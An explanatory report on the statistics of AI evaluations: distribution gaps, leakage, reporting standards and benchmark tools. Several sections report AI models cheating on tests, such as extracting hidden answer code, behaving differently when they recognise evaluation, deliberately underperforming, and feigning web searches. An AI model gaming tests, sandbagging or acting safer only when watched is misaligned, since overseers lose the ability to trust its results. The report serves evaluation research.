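Tests can differ from use without any intent to deceive. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose the unsafe kind of input makes up 0.01% of tests and 20% of use. Then 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of containing none. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that with N tests, any judge's chance of flagging the unsafe system exceeds its chance of flagging a safe one by at most N times the distance between the two systems' results on a single test. Here, that limit is 1,000 × 0.01%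 = 10 percentage points, however capable the judge is.

### Measuring the distance

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates the distance by sorting tasks into fixed categories and comparing their shares in test and in use. This method misses differences within a category. Splitting a category can reveal more differences but cannot remove any, so the estimate is a lower limit, apart from sampling error.

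A classifier also gives a lower limit. If it labels a share t of tests as tests, and wrongly labels a share u of real inputs as tests, then d is at least t − u. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran this comparison at OpenAI. GPT-5.2 produced the runs, and separate calls to GPT-5.2 judged whether each was a test. They flagged 98.9% to 100% of runs in every group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The distance is therefore at least about 0.935, and 1,000 clean tests of these kinds would leave the failure rate in use anywhere up to 94%. (The classifier saw the answers as well as the inputs. Under the bound's assumption this makes no difference, because the same input leads to the same distribution of answers.)

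In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated the tools in employees' coding sessions and asked a model based on GPT-5.4 to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one. It chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. This result doesn't set an upper limit on detection, because a stronger model, or one that looks at other features, might still tell the runs apart. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool results can expose even simulations that start from real conversations, and that a test that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

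*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses information theory to show that a system's actions can differ between test and use only to the extent that its context contains information about which of the two it is in.

### Leakage and tuning

The bounds for Huber's contamination model also apply to leakage, with the leaked questions as the bad items. If 20% of the questions have leaked and a model passes 95% of those but 70% of the rest, it scores 75%. Unlike most faults, leakage normally shifts the score in a known direction, upward, which narrows the range of possible pass rates on the rest. If the model passes leaked questions at least as often as the rest, a score of 75% with at most 20% leaked means its pass rate on the rest is between 69% and 75%. Without that assumption, the upper limit would be 94%.

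Evaluators often look for leakage by comparing scores on public questions with scores on fresh or private ones. Suppose a model scores 75% on 500 public questions and 70% on 200 fresh ones. The gap is 5 ± 7.4 points, so a test of this size would probably miss a five-point leakage effect. The fresh questions may also be harder. If an older model, trained before either set was published, scores two points lower on the fresh set, leakage can account for only three of the five points. METR's comparison with its private tasks had both problems, since a handful of tasks accounted for nearly all of the fall in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon.

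Answers can also leak during the test. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in its multi-agent runs that the original check had missed. Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

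Comparing public with private questions cannot detect tuning that helps equally with both. In a post for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so gradable tasks will overstate real performance unless evaluators make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which he thinks is hard to do. Private questions can also be as recognisable as public ones. GPT-5.2 identified the two private test sets used by Williams and colleagues as easily as the public sets.

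### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated 50% time horizon depends mainly on how METR scores these runs.

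| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Assumption, if the estimand is ability without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would otherwise have failed |
| Missing | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well as in its honest runs on tasks of that length |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – | Sol would otherwise have succeeded |

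The intervals come from resampling the tasks with the scoring rule held fixed, so neither includes uncertainty about the rule. Merging them into one range from 5 to 11,400 hours would not give a 95% interval, because nobody knows how probable each assumption is. There is also no reason to favour the range where they overlap, 13 to 40 hours.

For a plain success rate, scoring the cheating runs first as failures and then as successes would give the lower and upper limits of a range, as it did for crashed runs. But a fitted horizon can fall when failures are changed to successes, as Opus 4.6's did when METR made that change on easy tasks. The true horizon for Sol may therefore lie outside the range between the first and last rows.

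METR does not call any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depends on which cheating METR detects and how it scores that cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks, and two of the estimates are far above 16 hours, the most that METR trusts its suite to measure. The wording of the prompts and instructions can also change how often a model cheats. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

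The 11.3-hour estimate is easier to defend for a customer who wants to know how often Sol solves a task within the rules, because cheating is then a failure by definition. METR had a different estimand. It wanted to know what Sol is capable of, and a run in which Sol cheated doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the task honestly.

### How often systems recognise tests

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways, and the percentages are not comparable. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all conventional tests when asked, but that does not show how often it thinks about being tested unprompted. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 stated in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

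Newer models show more awareness on several measures. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model can be aware that it is being evaluated without saying so in its written reasoning. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never stated such awareness. Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score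 of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness are linked to a concrete choice by the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

### Whether behaviour changes

cheema objects that Anthropic's card gives almost no indication of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or in size. The objection is sound. A judge who links an internal signal to a choice has not shown what the model would have done without the signal, and the choice may have been harmless.

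The most direct evidence comes from changing only the cue. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line that told the model the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative. It used a single artificial environment, so it shows that such a cue can change Fable 5.2's behaviour but not how much awareness distorts other tests.

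Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a broader experiment by Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues on ten mostly older models. The researchers gave the models everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside one of 32 values, such as sympathy. Averaged over the values, the models followed the rule 5 to 50 percentage points more often when a cue suggested they were being monitored than when it suggested they were not. The rules differed in wording from value to value, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of a value from that of the wording.

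Recognising a test does not always make a system look safer. Infobae reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in roughly matched cases from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 points. Their outputs mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% where it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen conclude that the guess about the purpose matters more than recognising the test. However, they did not assign the guesses at random, and a confusing warning could cause both a wrong guess and a failure.

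Developers also suppress internal signals associated with test awareness and observe how the model's behaviour changes. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by Ivanov, this moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes to the model's internal activity had much smaller effects, so the increase is unlikely to be the result of disturbance alone. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. However, the suppressed signals may also contribute to ordinary caution, in which case some of the increase in misaligned behaviour is unrelated to test awareness.

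If a system might behave well only when it recognises a test, a clean result loses much of its value. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of n clean tests by the factor

[ (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

which multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe. Here q₁ and q₀ are the chances that an unsafe and an acceptable system fail a single test. With q₁ = 1% and q₀ = 0.5%, 1,000 clean tests divide the odds by about 150. An unsafe system that recognises every test and then behaves well has the same q as a safe one, so the factor is 1 for any number of tests.

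Test results still provide some evidence if the system doesn't recognise every test. Suppose an unsafe system would fail 20% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and it fails to recognise a random 1.1% of tests. Then q₁ is 0.22%, and 1,000 tests without a failure reduce the odds that the system is this unsafe one, rather than one that never fails, by a factor of about 9. But if the system recognises tests by their common format, it will probably recognise all of them or none, and the 1,000 results will provide little more information than one.

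This affects how to interpret OpenAI's published result for GPT-6 Astra, which never went beyond the authorised target in a test modelled on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond it 48% of the time. The improvement on that test is real, but OpenAI notes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such problems. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less of it.

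### Deliberate underperformance

A system can deliberately score low on a test of dangerous capabilities, which evaluators call sandbagging. If it deliberately fails a share s of the tasks it could solve, its true ability is the observed score divided by 1 − s. An observed score of 30% implies a true ability of 60% if s is one half, and anything from 30% to 100% if s is unknown. A low score on such a test is therefore weaker evidence about the system's ability than a high score is.

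Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report treats deliberate underperformance by a model as possible but not proven. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says a model could lower its scores because people instructed it to or on its own initiative, for example to improve its chances of deployment.

Claims that particular models hold back on tests are still disputed. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on high-level biology tests, and thezvi's best guess is that it recognised the tests and held back. But one outside group found large improvements in biology, and another found both gains and losses. These mixed results could also come from differences between the tests, ordinary noise or refusals. Showing that the model held back would require evidence that it does better on the same tasks under other conditions.

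### Remedies

| Remedy | Assumption it replaces | Assumption it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests drawn from real use | Invented test inputs resemble real ones | Past use resembles future use, and simulated tools behave like real ones |
| Sealed items | The developer did not train on the published questions | The items stay secret, and training on similar tasks gives no special advantage |
| Inspection of runs | Every pass is a legitimate solution | Reviewers recognise violations |
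| A stated bound on d | Test and use have the same distribution | The true distance is no larger than stated |

Tests drawn from real use have the best supporting evidence. Williams and colleagues took past conversations, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. For GPT-5.4, they committed to forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before seeing the rates in real use. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

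The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not significantly better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Simulations can also miss rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones.

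Sealed items, as in NIST's sequestered test programme, protect against leakage but not recognition. Inspecting runs can catch cheating and leaks that leave traces. METR searches its runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review whatever is flagged. This can still miss cheating in runs that nobody flagged. If reviewers also checked 300 randomly chosen passes and found no cheating, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of passes involve cheating they could recognise.

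Stating a bound on d makes the remaining assumption explicit. After 1,000 tests with no failures, a claim that the system fails at most 1% of the time in use requires d to be at most 0.007. A classifier can refute that bound, but none can confirm it. OpenAI's classifier would easily refute it for conventional tests.

Checking a random sample of real runs after release removes the gap between test conditions and real use for that period, and lets the evaluator compare the forecast with what happened. These checks come too late to inform the release decision, and the graders must still recognise failures. Williams and colleagues caution that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on a model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do.

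## What to report

A reader cannot check for clustering, crashed runs, cheating or selection from a score of 80% alone. Each check needs other numbers, and an evaluator can report most of them in about ten lines.

### A report in ten lines

Suppose a developer tests a coding agent on 500 tasks, five from each of 100 code repositories, with one run per task. Of the 500 runs, 384 pass the automatic tests, 96 fail them, and 20 crash because the developer's server goes down. The developer would usually drop the crashed runs and report a score of 384/480 = 80%. A fuller report of the same results could read as follows.

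| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimand | Share of tasks that the agent solves within the rules in one attempt, for repositories like these |
| 2. Error model | Repositories are independent, and crashed runs resemble the rest |
| 3. Assumptions known to be false | Tasks in one repository are unrelated; every automatic test is sound; users bring the same mix of tasks |
| 4. Model-light estimate | 78.1% (95% interval 72.7 to 83.5), clustered by repository |
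| 5. Model-based estimate | 77.9% (72.6 to 82.4), mixed model |
| 6. Other defensible analysis | 75.0% if crashed runs count as failures |
| 7. Bounds, before sampling error | 75.0% to 79.0% for any outcome of the crashed runs; 73.7% to 83.2% if up to 5% of tasks are also faulty; at least 62.5% if Λ = 1.5 |
| 8. Attempts | Best of six combinations of prompt and settings, all tried on these tasks; lower limit 71.5% after allowing for this |
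| 9. Excluded, failed and cheating runs | 20 crashed and excluded; 96 failed; 9 passed by cheating and count as failures |
| 10. Item-level data | Outcome, repository and log for every run |

The estimand comes first because it determines how to count the nine cheating runs. Under line 1 they count as failures, which gives a score of 375/480 = 78.1%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, it would not be safe to assume they are failures if the estimand were capability. A developer who chose the estimand after seeing the results could pick the one with the higher score.

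The model-light estimate is a plain average with a clustered standard error, here 2.8 points. The mixed model, of the kind NIST describes in AI 800-3, also assumes that repository difficulty is normally distributed. The two estimates agree here, so the extra assumption makes little difference. If they were several points apart, the evaluator would need to find out why before relying on the mixed model.

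Each bound needs a reason for its ε or Λ. In this example, experts rechecked 59 random tasks and found no faults, which supports a limit of 5%. If 25 of the 500 tasks are faulty, the pass rate on the sound ones could be between 350/475 and 395/475. The Λ of 1.5 is only an assumption about users. If a judge had graded the runs, line 7 would also give its sensitivity and specificity and the number of human grades behind them.

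To allow for six attempts, the developer subtracts 2.39 standard errors from the estimate rather than 1.64, so the lower limit falls from 73.6% to 71.5%. A leaderboard operator who has every entry's results could publish a RULER correction instead.

Suppose a buyer requires 70%. A bare score of 80% is well above that. The fuller report gives a lower limit of 71.5%, which also meets the requirement, but the limit falls to 68.1% if the crashes count as failures. Rerunning the 20 crashed tasks would show, with little effort, whether they should. The 62.5% bound is a separate problem, which the buyer can address only with evidence about their own mix of tasks.

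With item-level data, other people can recompute the first nine lines and compare this agent with another on the same tasks. The developer can publish the outcomes under task numbers and keep the tasks secret.

### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

The published 80% depends on two choices, one about crashed runs and one about cheating. Each cell below gives the score for one combination.

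| | Crashed runs dropped | Crashed runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as success | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Cheating runs dropped | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Cheating counts as failure | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The usual report contains the highest of the six scores. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced this kind of table in 2016 under the name multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the reasonable choices in preparing the data, runs the analysis with every combination of them and reports all the results.

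Specification-curve analysis, which Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson published in 2020, also includes choices of statistical model and adds a significance test:

1. List the analyses that are sensible, statistically valid and not duplicates of one another.
2. Plot the results in order of size, and mark below each one the choices that produced it.
3. Test all the results together by repeating every analysis on data in which there is no true effect.

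To carry out step 3 when comparing two agents, an evaluator could toss a coin for each repository to decide whether to swap the agents' results, and then recompute the median lead across analyses. After several thousand rounds, the evaluator counts how often this median lead is at least as large as the real one. The analyses are related because they all use the same data, and this method accounts for that. The test shows whether the agents differ at all but not which analysis is right.

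The main objection is that a spread of results is not a probability distribution. Four of the six scores in the table are above 76.5%, but that doesn't make a true value above 76.5% twice as likely as one below it. The median of the six is 77.5%. If the analyst repeated each analysis that drops crashed runs with, say, slightly different repository weights, the median would rise to about 78.1% without any new evidence. Weighting the analyses would turn the spread into a distribution, but someone would have to justify the weights. The analyses can also share an error. All six scores here rely on the same automatic tests, so comparing them would not reveal a faulty test.

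In a related objection, Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that a multiverse should contain only equally justified alternatives, because poor ones can hide a real effect among meaningless results. In the example, line 1 defines cheating as failure, so only the bottom row belongs in the multiverse, and the report needs just two scores. METR's alternative fits were more useful than a mechanical list of combinations because METR checked how well each fit predicted results on tasks not used to fit it.

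### The DashArena ranking

In the DashArena benchmark (Wang and Deng, 2026), language models build interactive data dashboards and a judge picks the better of two. Wang and Deng ranked seven models and a set of human-made dashboards on 120 tasks, then repeated the ranking in several ways.

| Change | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|
| Thurstone–Mosteller model (normal curve) or average win rates instead of Bradley–Terry | None |
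| Equal weight for every task | None |
| Equal weight for every topic | Two neighbours with overlapping intervals swap places |
| One topic left out | No entry moves more than two places |
| Random 100 of the 120 tasks, 300 times | First place and the top three never change |
| A different judge, on 560 pairs of dashboards | 2 of 28 pairs of entries change order |

The first check is weaker than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry order and the order of average win rates could hardly have disagreed. The two orders are always the same when all pairs meet equally often, and 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons among eight entries on 120 tasks remained in the data.

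The subsampling check is also weaker evidence than "never" suggests, because each sample shares 100 tasks with the full set. A sample's result typically differs from the full result by less than half a standard error, so a lead of only 1.3 standard errors would have a better than even chance of holding in all 300 samples. First place is uncertain, since Wang and Deng report that GPT-5.5's confidence interval overlaps that of the human dashboards.

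Changing the judge is the most informative check, because the assumption about grading is the one most likely to be wrong. The main judge agreed with the human majority on 79.8% of 99 pairs and the replacement judge agreed on 68.7%, yet the two produced similar rankings. This similarity makes it less likely that the ranking reflects one judge's peculiarities, but the two judges could still share a preference.

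### How much developers and researchers report

Few publications come close to reporting all ten lines. The review of more than 400 benchmark papers found statistics in only 16% of them, and according to Arawjo, it counted statistics of any kind, whether or not they were the right ones.

Developers' reports on new models give more detail, but unevenly. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological misuse risk, to assess how three reports from spring 2025 described such tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

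Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria fully or partly, and eight fully. These counts are a best case, because a criterion counted if a single test in any report met it. For individual tests, Gemini's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include giving an example question, describing fully how the testers elicited the model's answers, and stating what result would have refuted the conclusion.

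One missing detail concealed a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It had used a version with one correct option per question. When the test's makers required models to identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The o3 report named the easier format but did not explain how it might affect the result. (The harder format became the recommended one only after the report came out.)

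Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so their sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it was. On the other hand, McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, and STREAM did not exist when the developers wrote these reports, so the comparison shows only their practice before they had the checklist.

STREAM covers several of the ten lines, including uncertainty, the number of runs, alternative test conditions and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders. Its summary checklist has no item for excluded runs or for the number of versions the developer tried.

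### NIST's draft guide

On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026), NIST wants evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and qualify their claims suitably.

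In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers asked NIST to add reliability as an objective. An average cannot show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. The ten-line report cannot show this either, because its agent attempted each task only once.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which an international network issued in July, links to the initial version. NIST has since moved on to studies of how much AI helps people with a task. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it released a draft on these studies, SP 2400-801, in November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies must now use instead of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI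 Incident Response Practices* explains.

In June 2026, administration officials told the NIST centre behind AI 800-2 to stop releasing model assessments while they implemented an executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### Sequestered and sealed tests

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme tests models on data that their developers never see. In its road map of 24 July, NIST (2026) described a launch with three tests and results from a single model. The tests concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks in four phases and to publish measures of uncertainty with every score.

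Keeping the test data secret prevents leakage, but it does not make three tests representative of a wider range of problems. NIST's *FAQs* therefore warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. In this report's terms, the programme measures benchmark accuracy on each dataset.

The same NIST centre also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a held-out benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports an accuracy of roughly 67% for the best models but no margin of error. If the questions were independent, the margin would be ±3.8 points.

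In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a sealed exam that would also control what developers submit. Organisers would publish the rules in advance but keep even the types of task secret. Each developer would commit to a fixed version of its model before the exam, and the organisers would run all the entries in one harness. They would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted tasks beforehand, so that anyone could check later that the tasks hadn't changed. After scoring, they would release the tasks and the code.

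This design would stop developers from tuning a model to the questions or choosing the best of several scores on them. It would not stop a system from recognising the test, and it would do less about sampling error. Suppose an exam has ten surprise task types with 50 questions each, and results within a type have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 questions give as much information about performance on new task types as about 85 independent ones.

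### evalci and evalstats

Two free Python packages now do much of the arithmetic. *evalci* takes a table with one row per question and model, calculates confidence intervals, tests paired differences and corrects for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026) used it to compare all 36 pairs of nine models on their published MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

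This example shows why item-level data matter. Chandrahas had only each model's total score, so he could not pair the results by question. The three gaps that were not significant after correction for 36 comparisons were each slightly more than two standard errors. If the correlation between models were 0.5, pairing would raise the smallest gap, 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, from about 2.2 standard errors to 3.1. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper limit on the number of non-significant gaps. But his calculation treats all 14,042 questions as independent, and if results within a subject are correlated, the number could be higher than three.

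*evalstats*, which Arawjo developed, chooses a method based on the type and amount of data. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions. It corrects a judge's scores with prediction-powered inference if the user supplies human grades for a random sample of answers.

Arawjo's simulations show that good agreement between the judge and people does not prevent false positives. On five-point ratings, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

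Both packages still make several assumptions by default.

| Assumption | evalci | evalstats |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions are independent | Yes, unless the user calls a separate function for clusters | Yes |
| The grades are correct | Yes | Yes, unless the user supplies human grades, which must then be correct and randomly sampled |
| Users' tasks resemble the test questions | Yes | Yes |
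| The table contains every attempt | Yes | Yes |

No package can check the last assumption from the table alone. If the developer in the invented example enters only the best of its six combinations, both packages will analyse that combination as if it were the only one.
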